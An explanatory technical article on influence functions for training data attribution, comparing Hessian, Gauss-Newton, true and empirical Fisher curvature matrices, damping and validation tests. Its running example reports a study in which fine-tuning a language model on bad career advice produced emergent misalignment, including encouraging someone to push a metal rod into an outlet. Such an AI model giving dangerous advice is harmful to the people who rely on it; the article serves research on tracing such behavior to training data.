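# How curvature approximations change influence-function attributions of model behavior to training data

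## What an influence function measures

An influence function estimates how a trained model's behavior would change if one of its training examples had more or less weight. It is a method of training data attribution, which aims to determine how much each training example contributed to a given behavior. The idea comes from robust statistics, where *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used the first derivative of an estimator to study its robustness. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique to deep learning. The calculation needs a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained model's parameters. Practitioners can't compute this matrix for a large model, so they approximate it, and the choice of approximation can change which examples appear most influential.

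In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that mostly had nothing to do with careers, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A second language model classified about 45 percent of its answers to 44 test questions as misaligned. In one of those questions, someone wants to push a metal rod into an electrical outlet for a bet.

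Suppose the model tells that person to go ahead, and we want to know which of the 5,900 examples are responsible. One of them advises a customer service representative to explain a three-year career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Another recommends a beginner's course in Scrum, a way of organizing software projects, to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. Both give bad advice, but one may have contributed more to the model's answer than the other.

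The loss of an example measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Training adjusts the parameters, the model's internal numbers, to lower the average loss. The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The query is a number that represents the behavior under investigation, and it also has a gradient. In the electrical outlet example, the simplest query is the loss on the harmful answer. Paulo and colleagues used a broader query. They sampled ten answers to every question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its alignment score was from that question's average, so that features common to all the answers, such as being in English, would largely cancel.

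The direct way to find the responsible examples is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again without it, and comparing the model's response to the query before and after. For the career advice this takes 5,900 fine-tuning runs, and in practice many more, because two runs on the same data differ in random initialization and data order, and one example's effect can easily disappear in that variation. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) cites earlier work that traced much of the mismatch between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining to this randomness. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every altered dataset they tested, and at that rate leaving out each example in turn would take 70,800 runs.

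### From retraining to a formula

The influence function replaces all this retraining with a derivative. Write J(θ) for the average loss over the N training examples when the parameters are θ, and θ₀ for the parameters of the finished model, which the derivation takes to be the minimum of J. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let the parameters settle at the new minimum:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

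Here L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to zero gives back θ₀. Setting it to −1/N cancels the example's own share of the average, which amounts to deleting it. At a minimum the gradient (written ∇) is zero, so for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this condition with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The second term leaves ∇L(z, θ₀). Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

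dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

An investigator cares about the query q rather than the parameters. By the chain rule, the rate of change of q is its gradient with respect to the parameters times the rate of change of the parameters.

dq/dε = −∇q(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

Deleting the example means a step of −1/N, so the two minus signs cancel. The factor 1/N is the same for every example and drops out of any ranking. What remains is the influence score:

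score(z) = ∇q(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The influence score is the query gradient times the inverse curvature matrix times the training example's gradient. When the query is a loss, a positive score means that the loss would have been higher without the example. If the query is the loss on the harmful answer about the outlet, examples with high positive scores made that answer more likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight instead of removing it, which reverses the sign, so readers who compare papers need to check which convention each one uses.

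The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upward in every direction there, and that deleting one example changes little enough for a linear estimate to work. Neural networks usually break the first two assumptions. The standard fix replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which also changes what the score estimates. Koh and Liang still got encouraging results when they compared predicted and actual changes in loss. The two matched closely for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the assumptions hold, and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network that had not converged. However, the 0.86 covers only the 100 images with the largest predicted influence, and the retraining started from the finished parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

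### What the inverse Hessian does

In a model with only two parameters, the training loss might form a long, narrow valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. The trained model sits at the lowest point, where the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. Removing one example shifts that point. If the example's gradient points across the valley, the model hardly moves, because even a small step greatly raises the loss on the remaining examples. A gradient of the same size along the floor moves the model much further. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points.

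The directions across and along the valley are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvature in each direction is its eigenvalue. A real network's Hessian has as many eigenvectors as the network has parameters, and each eigenvector typically mixes many parameters. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian divides its component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, which shrinks the components in steep directions and enlarges those in flat ones.

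Accounting for curvature can reverse the ranking of two training examples, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it, and the query gradient is 1 in both directions. Example A has a gradient of 5 across and 1 along; example B has 1 across and 3 along. The plain dot product of the gradients gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 4. The influence score is 5/100 + 1/1 = 1.05 for A and 1/100 + 3/1 = 3.01 for B. A's influence score is lower because its gradient points mostly across the valley, where the other examples keep the model from moving far.

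Attribution by the dot product of the two gradients, or by the cosine of the angle between them, is called gradient similarity. It makes no curvature correction, which is the same as treating the Hessian as the identity matrix. This can give wrong attributions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and picked a 7 as the test image. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of two images. Under the full formula, many training 7s turned out to make the model worse at recognizing the test image.

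Dividing by an eigenvalue close to zero is a problem because a tiny and perhaps badly estimated curvature can dominate the whole score. A negative eigenvalue is worse, because it flips the sign of that direction's contribution. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. Koh and Liang added 0.01 for their unconverged network. The size of the constant also changes how much each direction counts. A small constant affects only the flattest directions, but one much larger than all the eigenvalues makes them nearly equal, so the ranking approaches that of gradient similarity. In the two-parameter example, A overtakes B once the damping exceeds 98.

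| Curvature correction | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient similarity) | 6 | 4 |
| Hessian, no damping | 1.05 | 3.01 |
| Hessian, damping of 10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Hessian, damping of 1,000 | 0.0055 | 0.0039 |

Hong and colleagues avoided damping in their main comparison of curvature matrices because they thought damping would make it unfair. Instead, they ignored every direction whose eigenvalue was smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value, which loses the information in those directions.

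### Why nobody inverts the matrix

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is about 49 billion billion entries, and the work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Fine-tuning only a small add-on to the model, as Paulo and colleagues did, makes the Hessian smaller, but an add-on with ten million parameters would still have a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries.

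Computing the score requires only the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which is the inverse Hessian multiplied by one gradient, and not the inverse Hessian itself. A researcher who starts from the query gradient computes this product once, then takes its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Starting from the training examples would require a separate, computationally demanding product for each one.

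Even a single inverse-Hessian-vector product is hard to compute. Iterative solvers can approximate it without forming the Hessian, but each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note that accurate results often take thousands of steps. They instead used EK-FAC, a structured approximation whose inverse takes little computation to apply, on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC is faster because it replaces the Hessian with a different matrix, which may change the ranking of training examples.

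### Two ways to check a ranking

The EK-FAC ranking of Paulo and colleagues places the undercover-agent story among the ten most influential examples of bad career advice and the beginner's Scrum course among the ten least influential. This seems sensible, since the first is brazen and the second merely unhelpful, but plausibility is weak evidence that a ranking is accurate. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls manual inspection of top examples subjective and often unreliable. In computer vision, for instance, two images can look alike to a person even though training on one has little effect on how the model handles the other.

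Park and colleagues proposed a test based on retraining, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the model's result on the query. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, averaged over queries, with signs set so that 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means no relation. Removing many examples at once produces a larger signal than removing one, but the test still takes a lot of computation. Hong and colleagues trained 5,000 networks for a single setting (100 subsets, 50 runs on each), on a training set of only 1,617 small images of digits.

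A low LDS can result from noisy retraining as well as from poor attribution. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that randomness between runs pulls the measured correlation toward zero. If the noise variance is r times the variance caused by the choice of subset, and the tester averages R runs per subset, an ordinary correlation shrinks by a factor of √(1 + r/R), and a rank correlation behaves similarly. For an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, they estimate r at 3.43 for the median query, so with five runs per subset a true correlation of 0.50 would measure about 0.39. For a BERT language model on a question-answering task, r was only 0.19, and the shrinkage is negligible. For any one query, the shrinkage is the same for every method tested on the same runs, so it should not reorder the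 methods, but it narrows the gaps between them and makes scores from different experiments hard to compare. Using too few subsets adds a separate bias, and when Vary and colleagues corrected for it, 32 subsets gave the accuracy of 96.

The LDS would have other gaps even with unlimited retraining. It tests sums of individual scores, so it cannot measure how well a method captures interactions between examples. If either of two near-duplicates is enough to teach the model a bad habit, deleting one changes nothing and deleting both removes the habit. Adding two separate scores cannot represent this pattern. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that one predictor of retraining outcomes reached a rank correlation of 0.738 when it could use interactions, but its LDS was 0.386. Rank correlation also ignores the size of effects, so a method can order every subset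 correctly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much harmful behavior a deletion would remove. Finally, random subsets rarely leave out a whole cluster of similar examples, which is what an investigator acting on a ranking would want to do.

Precision at k is a narrower measure, the fraction of the k highest-scoring examples that come from the source of a behavior. The tester sets up the experiment so that this source is known in advance. Sindlinger and colleagues, who mostly use k = 10, separate out the training sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction and look for them among the top ten for a query that depends on it. The result is easy to interpret, and the measure is close to how an investigator uses a ranking, which is to look at the top of the list.

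Precision in the top k depends heavily on what the tester considers the source of the behavior. If the filter misses some of the relevant sentences, correct retrievals are counted as errors. Indirect evidence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", but it also counts as a miss if the filter looks only for reflexive pronouns. Precision also leaves out everything below the top k, including examples that worked against the behavior. High precision doesn't establish cause either, since a keyword search can fill its top ten with sentences from the right source without using the model.

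## From the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix

EK-FAC, which produced the ranking of the career-advice examples, approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix rather than the full Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the part of the Hessian that remains if we treat the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues, which makes it much safer to invert than the Hessian.

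### Splitting the Hessian

The loss on a training example is computed in two stages. The network uses its parameters to turn the input into outputs, and the loss function compares these outputs with the correct answer. In a language model, the outputs are one number per possible next token, and the loss function includes the softmax, which turns these numbers into probabilities.

Write fᵢ(θ) for the outputs on example i, and fᵢₖ(θ) for output number k. We need three more symbols:

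- Mᵢ, the Jacobian, contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters.
- eᵢ, the output error, contains the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a squared loss ½(prediction − target)², it is the prediction minus the target. For a language model, it is the predicted probability of each token, minus 1 for the token that actually came next.
- Cᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

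By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on example i is Mᵢᵀeᵢ. Differentiating again with the product rule and averaging over the N examples gives

H = G + R

G = (1/N) Σᵢ Mᵢᵀ Cᵢ Mᵢ

R = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²fᵢₖ

The Gauss-Newton matrix G contains the curvature of the loss function, mapped into parameter space by the Jacobian. The residual R contains the curvature of the network itself, with each output's curvature weighted by the error on that output. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) also derives G by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters and taking the Hessian of the resulting loss.

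For any direction v, the curvature vᵀGv is an average of terms (Mᵢv)ᵀCᵢ(Mᵢv), none of which is negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Even then, vᵀRv may be negative. How the Hessian splits into G and R depends on which steps count as part of the network and which as part of the loss. Martens reports that Nicol Schraudolph, who extended the Gauss-Newton matrix to convex losses in general, advised counting final steps such as the softmax as part of the loss, because G then includes their curvature. With that choice, G for a language model also equals the true Fisher, a matrix built from gradients.

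### When the residual is small

The residual vanishes if every output error is zero. For least-squares problems, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) proves that the gap between the two matrices is at most the sum of the absolute errors times a bound on the curvature of any one output. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients Mᵢᵀeᵢ sum to zero, but the individual errors can remain, so the residual may not vanish. A language model usually can't eliminate these errors, because most text has several plausible next words.

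The residual is also small if the outputs are nearly linear in the parameters, since ∇²fᵢₖ is then close to zero, however large the errors are. Hong and colleagues cite theory that predicts this near-linearity for very wide networks, given a suitable initialization and a small learning rate.

The ReLU, the most common piecewise-linear activation, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Wherever the Hessian of a ReLU network exists, it equals G in the blocks that pair weights from the same layer, but the two can differ in the blocks that pair weights from different layers. This is because the output is piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer, while weights in different layers multiply each other. Hong and colleagues give the example w₂·ReLU(w₁x), whose mixed second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ is x whenever w₁x is positive. Martens's conclusion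 that the whole Hessian equals G wherever it exists is therefore only partly right. K-FAC and EK-FAC keep only the within-layer blocks, so for a ReLU network it makes no difference whether they start from the Hessian or G. Most current language models use smooth activations and attention, so this exact agreement doesn't hold for them.

### An example with two weights

If both weights are positive and the input is 1, the ReLU network above outputs w₁·w₂. Its squared-error loss on one training example with target y is ½(w₁·w₂ − y)². At w = (1, 1), the output is 1, the Jacobian is (1, 1) and C is 1, so every entry of G is 1, whatever the target. The residual adds the output error, 1 − y, to the two off-diagonal entries.

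| Target y | Output error | Hessian, row by row | Hessian eigenvalue along (1, 1) | Hessian eigenvalue along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | (1, −2), (−2, 1) | −1 | 3 |

At y = 1 the error is zero and the Hessian equals G. At y = 2 the Hessian is the identity matrix, so the influence score equals gradient similarity. G still has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and with a little damping its inverse amplifies the direction (1, −1) far more than (1, 1). Moving along (1, −1) raises one weight and lowers the other, leaving the output unchanged to first order. At y = 4 the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

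Suppose a training example and a query loss both have the gradient (1, 1) at this last point. The dot product of the gradients is 2, and a training step on the example would lower the query loss. But the inverse Hessian divides by −1, so the influence score is −2 and the example appears to have raised the query loss. The sign is wrong because the score is derived by tracking how a point of zero gradient moves when the example gets more weight. Along a direction of negative curvature, that point is a maximum, and the extra weight moves it toward higher loss on the example, whereas training moves the parameters toward lower loss.

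Damping corrects the sign only if the damping constant is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. A constant of 0.9 changes the eigenvalue of −1 to −0.1, and the score becomes −20. A constant of 1.1 changes it to 0.1, and the score becomes +20. With G, any positive constant gives the correct sign, and a constant of 0.1 gives a score of 0.95.

This problem can occur even when errors are small. At y = 0.9 the output error is 0.1, but the Hessian has eigenvalues of 2.1 and −0.1. *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians* (2026) studies how an accurate Gauss-Newton matrix and a Hessian with negative eigenvalues can coexist in least-squares problems. Even without a negative eigenvalue, inversion magnifies small differences between the two matrices. At y = 1.1 the eigenvalue along (1, −1) is 0.1 for the Hessian and 0 for G. With damping of 0.01, the inverses of these eigenvalues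 are about 9 and 100.

The Hessian doesn't always have a negative eigenvalue. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) computed exact Hessians for networks with one hidden layer on three tabular datasets. The training loss included a penalty on large weights, and the smallest eigenvalue was positive in all three cases, between about 0.0001 and 0.0009. However, training of large models usually stops well before it reaches a minimum.

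Martens gives two further reasons to prefer G. A convex loss with a lower bound cannot curve downward forever, so negative curvature is a poor guide to what happens further away. No example contributes negative curvature to G, so contributions from different examples cannot cancel, which makes G easier to estimate from a sample of the data. Both arguments come from optimization, where the aim is a good training step. Hong and colleagues warn that the residual may contain information that matters for influence, and in their retraining tests, dropping it did the most harm early in training.

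### The question that the Gauss-Newton score answers

So far G has been a stand-in for the Hessian. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that it is also the correct matrix for a different problem. They called the solution to that problem the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Take the finished parameters θ₀, whether or not training has converged, give example z an extra weight ε, and find

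θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θ₀)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term replaces the training loss. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss on example i rises above its tangent at the model's current outputs. Writing ℓᵢ(u) for the loss as a function of the outputs u, and u₀ for the current outputs,

Dᵢ(u, u₀) = ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(u₀) − eᵢᵀ(u − u₀)

This is zero at the current outputs and never negative for a convex loss. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For a language model, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. In both cases, the model's old predictions replace the original labels as targets.

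The second term is the change in the weight of z, as in the ordinary influence function. The third term penalizes movement away from θ₀ in parameter space, and λ is the damping constant. A larger λ means we are asking about a smaller adjustment to the finished model, so the choice of damping helps define the question as well as serving as a numerical fix.

To get the influence score, set the gradient of this objective to zero, as for the original formula. At ε = 0 both penalties are zero, so θ₀ is the minimum even if the model was still improving when training stopped. We then need the second derivatives of the divergence term at θ₀. They split into a Gauss-Newton part and a residual, just like those of the training loss, but the output errors are now measured against the model's own predictions. At θ₀ these errors are exactly zero, and so is the residual. Differentiating with respect to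 ε therefore gives

(G + λI) · dθ/dε = −∇L(z, θ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. After the same sign change as before, the score is

score(z) = ∇q(θ₀)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

In the two-weight example with y = 4, the divergence is ½(w₁·w₂ − 1)², because the model's output of 1 replaces the target. Every entry of its Hessian at (1, 1) is 1, as in the row for y = 1.

Researchers describe this formula in both ways. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the damped Gauss-Newton matrix an approximation to the training Hessian, while *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the resulting score the exact influence on a different object. The second description is correct for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but Choi, Heo and colleagues point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) that this doesn't guarantee accuracy for an actual deletion. They removed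 random groups of examples, found the PBRF by numerical optimization, and compared the change in test loss with the sum of the individual scores. The median R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.891 for a logistic regression with 30 percent of its data removed and 0.965 for an image classifier with 1 percent removed.

### Five sources of the gap from retraining

Bae and colleagues used the PBRF to explain why influence scores match leave-one-out retraining so poorly in neural networks. They went from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and measured how much each step changed the model's outputs on the training data.

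The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random initialization and continuing from the trained parameters. A network can have many equally good minima, and the starting point affects which one it reaches. The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the divergence term. Without this replacement, a model that had not converged would keep improving on all its data, and that improvement would mix with the effect of the deletion. The linearization error is the difference between the PBRF and its first-order approximation. The solver error comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product, here with the iterative method LiSSA.

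The table gives average distances for some of their models, based on 20 deletions each. The outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
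| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In every neural network that Bae and colleagues tested, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps are much larger than the errors from linearization and the inexact solver. They call the first three "gaps" because each is the difference between the answers to two different questions, whereas the errors are mistakes in answering one question. The two errors make up the largest share of the total in the small transformer, the only language model they tested, at about 5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in the FashionMNIST network. Removing a larger share of the training set sharply increased the linearization error, which matters to anyone who wants to delete a whole cluster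 of suspicious examples.

These distances don't show whether the ranking of examples changes, because they include the shift in outputs from extra training, which is much the same whichever example is missing. Correlations are more informative. For five networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, Bae and colleagues compared the changes in test loss predicted by influence functions with the measured changes. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining from scratch, but between 0.52 and 0.99 for the PBRF.

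They also repeated part of the experiment with the exact Hessian, using a small network on four datasets. As the derivation predicts, the Gauss-Newton scores matched the PBRF more closely on every dataset, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the Hessian scores. Neither set of scores predicted the effect of retraining from scratch, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.12 for Gauss-Newton and −0.24 to 0.32 for the Hessian. A better match to the PBRF is therefore not evidence of a better match to retraining.

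### Does the PBRF show what would have happened without the example?

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't need an exact prediction of retraining. Someone who deletes an example wants to know what it contributed, and extra training or a different minimum obscures this. They continued training twice from the finished model, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference, which largely cancels the effect of training for longer. On the same four datasets, influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with this difference, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 when the full-data run was not subtracted. The test does intervene on the training data, but only for the last part of the run.

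The PBRF can also help find bad data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training digits and ranked every example by its PBRF influence on its own loss. The top 20 percent contained more than 80 percent of the mislabeled examples. This tests whether the ranking finds unusual examples, but it doesn't show that the predicted effect of deleting them is right.

The PBRF and retraining can disagree even in a very simple model. Suppose that a model's output is a single weight w, that it has two identical training examples with a target of 4, and that training stops early at w = 1. Deleting one copy leaves the average loss unchanged, so gradient descent from the same starting point follows the same path and stops at 1 again. The deletion therefore has no effect. But each copy has a gradient of −3 under the squared loss, and G is 1, so without damping the first-order PBRF estimate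 for deleting one copy moves w from 1 to −0.5. The Hessian is also 1 here, so the disagreement comes from stopping early, not from replacing the Hessian with G. The score is still useful as a search tool, because the model did learn its output from the two copies together and an investigator would want to see both at the top of the list. But it would be false to claim that deleting just one of them would have changed the model's behavior.

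The PBRF also leaves out how one example can change what a model learns from others. If the undercover-agent story made the model quicker to learn from other brazen career advice, retraining without the story would weaken the effect of those examples too. The PBRF penalizes changes to the model's outputs on those examples, so it would miss much of this weakening. Grosse and colleagues expect scores based on the PBRF to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganizations of a model's internal representations. They checked their EK-FAC scores against the PBRF but did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand.

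Influence functions may still tell us something about retraining. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how changing the data affects the distribution of models that random initialization and data order can produce. They derive influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through the steps of training, without assuming that the loss is convex. On this view, a comparison with one retrained model per deletion, like that of Bae and colleagues, is too noisy to rule out a link between the influence scores and the average effect of retraining.

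I find this plausible, but a limit is not a guarantee about any particular training run.

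## The true Fisher and the empirical Fisher

For a language model, the Gauss-Newton matrix G equals the true Fisher, which is an average of products of gradients and needs no second derivatives. Those gradients use labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Several attribution methods for large models use the labels in the training data instead, which gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. Switching from one matrix to the other can reverse the influence ranking of two training examples.

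### One formula, two sources of labels

In a classifier the label is the correct class, and in a language model it is the token that actually comes next. Write p(y | xᵢ) for the probability that the model gives to label y on input xᵢ, and g(xᵢ, y) for the gradient of the loss −log p(y | xᵢ). The outer product ggᵀ of a gradient with itself is a matrix with one entry for each pair of parameters. The two matrices are

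True Fisher: F = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y p(y | xᵢ) g(xᵢ, y) g(xᵢ, y)ᵀ

Empirical Fisher: E = (1/N) Σᵢ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) g(xᵢ, yᵢ)ᵀ

F averages over every possible label, weighted by the model's probabilities, while E uses only yᵢ, the label in the training data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that E, despite its name, is not a sample estimate of F, because the training labels don't come from the model's distribution. Some statisticians instead use "empirical Fisher" for F, since F averages over observed inputs.

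To see why F equals G, recall that the gradient on example i is Mᵢᵀe, where Mᵢ is the Jacobian of the outputs and e is the output error. With a softmax and cross-entropy, e = π − u_y, where π lists the predicted probabilities and u_y has a 1 at label y and zeros elsewhere. Mᵢ doesn't depend on the label, so only the average of eeᵀ matters. If the labels come from the model, u_y averages to π and u_y u_yᵀ averages to diag(π), the matrix with π on its diagonal. Multiplying out gives

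average of eeᵀ = ππᵀ − ππᵀ − ππᵀ + diag(π) = diag(π) − ππᵀ

This is also Cᵢ, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The label enters the loss only through a linear term, which vanishes when differentiated twice, so Cᵢ doesn't depend on the label. Hence F = G. Martens also connects the two by noting that F is the average Hessian of the loss when labels are drawn from the model's predictions. The output errors then average to zero, and so does the residual part of the Hessian, which leaves G.

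The empirical Fisher replaces this average with the single product eᵢeᵢᵀ computed from the observed label. For example, if a two-class classifier has a single output, the log-odds of class 1, and gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, then C is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The squared error is 0.0001 if the label is 1 and 0.9801 if it is 0. The average of these two values, weighted by the classifier's probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, is 0.0099, but neither value equals it.

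E fits the definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix if only the logarithm counts as the loss and everything up to p, the probability of the observed label, counts as the network. Some researchers defend E on these grounds. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the argument, because this split makes the "output error" −1/p, which can never reach zero. A good fit therefore no longer makes the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton neglects small.

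### When the two matrices agree

Kunstner and colleagues give two conditions under which E approaches F, and both approach the Hessian, at the minimum of the training loss. Some setting of the parameters must reproduce the true distribution of labels given inputs, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find that setting. The usual summary, that E and F agree when the model fits the data well, omits most of what these conditions require.

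One of their counterexamples is least-squares regression with a perfect fit. E weights each example's term by its squared residual, so it goes to zero as the residuals do. F does not shrink to zero, and it approaches the Hessian. Large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are close to this case.

Other counterexamples violate the condition on the model. If a linear regression model assumes a noise variance of 1 but the true variance is 2, the squared residuals average about 2, so E is about twice F. Without damping, a uniform factor like this cannot change a ranking. But if the true relationship is curved and the model is a straight line, the residuals are larger for some inputs than for others, so E distorts some directions more than others. High accuracy does not guarantee that E approximates F well. In the paper's logistic regressions on 1,000 points, E was a good approximation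 only for the correctly specified model, which classified 73 percent of the points correctly because its classes overlapped more, while the misspecified models classified at least 85 percent correctly.

They also used both matrices to train linear models. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the two sometimes gave almost opposite update directions, but there was little difference between them when training began near the minimum. On a classification dataset called a1a, E worked well.

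Attribution usually happens at the end of training, which favors E, but the condition on data must still be met. A language model trained once or twice on most of its pretraining text probably comes closer to meeting it than one fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand examples.

### How one label can reverse a ranking

Suppose a binary classifier has two training examples, A and B, each with its own parameter direction. Moving along an example's direction changes its log-odds at a rate of 1 and leaves the other example's unchanged. The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 on both examples. A has label 1, but B has label 0, perhaps because of an annotation error. Their gradients are −0.01 and 0.99, respectively. The query gradient is 1 in both directions, and we sum the curvature over the two examples instead of averaging it. The table gives the absolute values of the influence scores.

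| Curvature matrix | Damping | Score of A (label 1) | Score of B (label 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | none | 1.01 | 100 |
| Empirical Fisher | none | 100 | 1.01 |
| True Fisher | 0.01 | 0.50 | 49.7 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (gradient similarity) | n/a | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The true Fisher has the same curvature, 0.0099, in both directions, so the scores are proportional to the gradients. The empirical Fisher has a curvature of 0.0001 for A and 0.9801 for B, the squares of their gradients. If an example with gradient g is the only one in its direction, its score is g/g², or 1/g, so a gradient 99 times as large gives 1/99 of the score. Kunstner and colleagues describe the same effect in optimization, where dividing by the empirical Fisher produces steps almost inversely proportional to the gradient.

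With damping λ, the score becomes g/(g² + λ), which rises with the size of the gradient until g reaches √λ and then falls. At a damping of 0.01, the score peaks at 5, when the gradient is 0.1. An isolated example would therefore outrank both A and B if the model gave its label a probability of 0.9. With much more damping, examples with larger gradients again get higher scores.

A score of 100 isn't a realistic forecast of what retraining without B would do, because the model is far from fitting B and the linear estimate is accurate only for small changes. But an investigator cares about how the two examples rank. Examples to which the model assigns low probability, including wrong labels, planted text and advice unlike anything else in the dataset, have large gradients. The empirical Fisher lowers the scores of these examples if few others have gradients in the same directions. It also raises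 the scores of isolated examples that the model has already memorized, whose gradients are close to zero.

### What changes when examples share a direction

Now suppose 100 examples share one direction, again with a predicted probability of 0.99 for class 1. If 99 of them have label 1 and one has label 0, the true Fisher is 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99, and the empirical Fisher is 99 × 0.0001 + 0.9801 = 0.99. The two agree because the model's probability matches the share of examples with label 1, as Kunstner and colleagues' conditions require. With either matrix, the mislabeled example scores 1 and each of the others scores 0.01. The mislabeled example's squared gradient still makes up most of the empirical sum, but all 100 examples now have the same divisor, so the larger gradient gets the larger score.

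Examples in the same direction share a curvature value, so their order is preserved, but the order of examples in different directions can change. For example, a second group of 100 examples might lie in another direction, with the same predictions but all labeled 1. The empirical Fisher in that direction is only 0.01, so each example scores 1, the same as the mislabeled example in the first group. Under the true Fisher, each scores 0.01.

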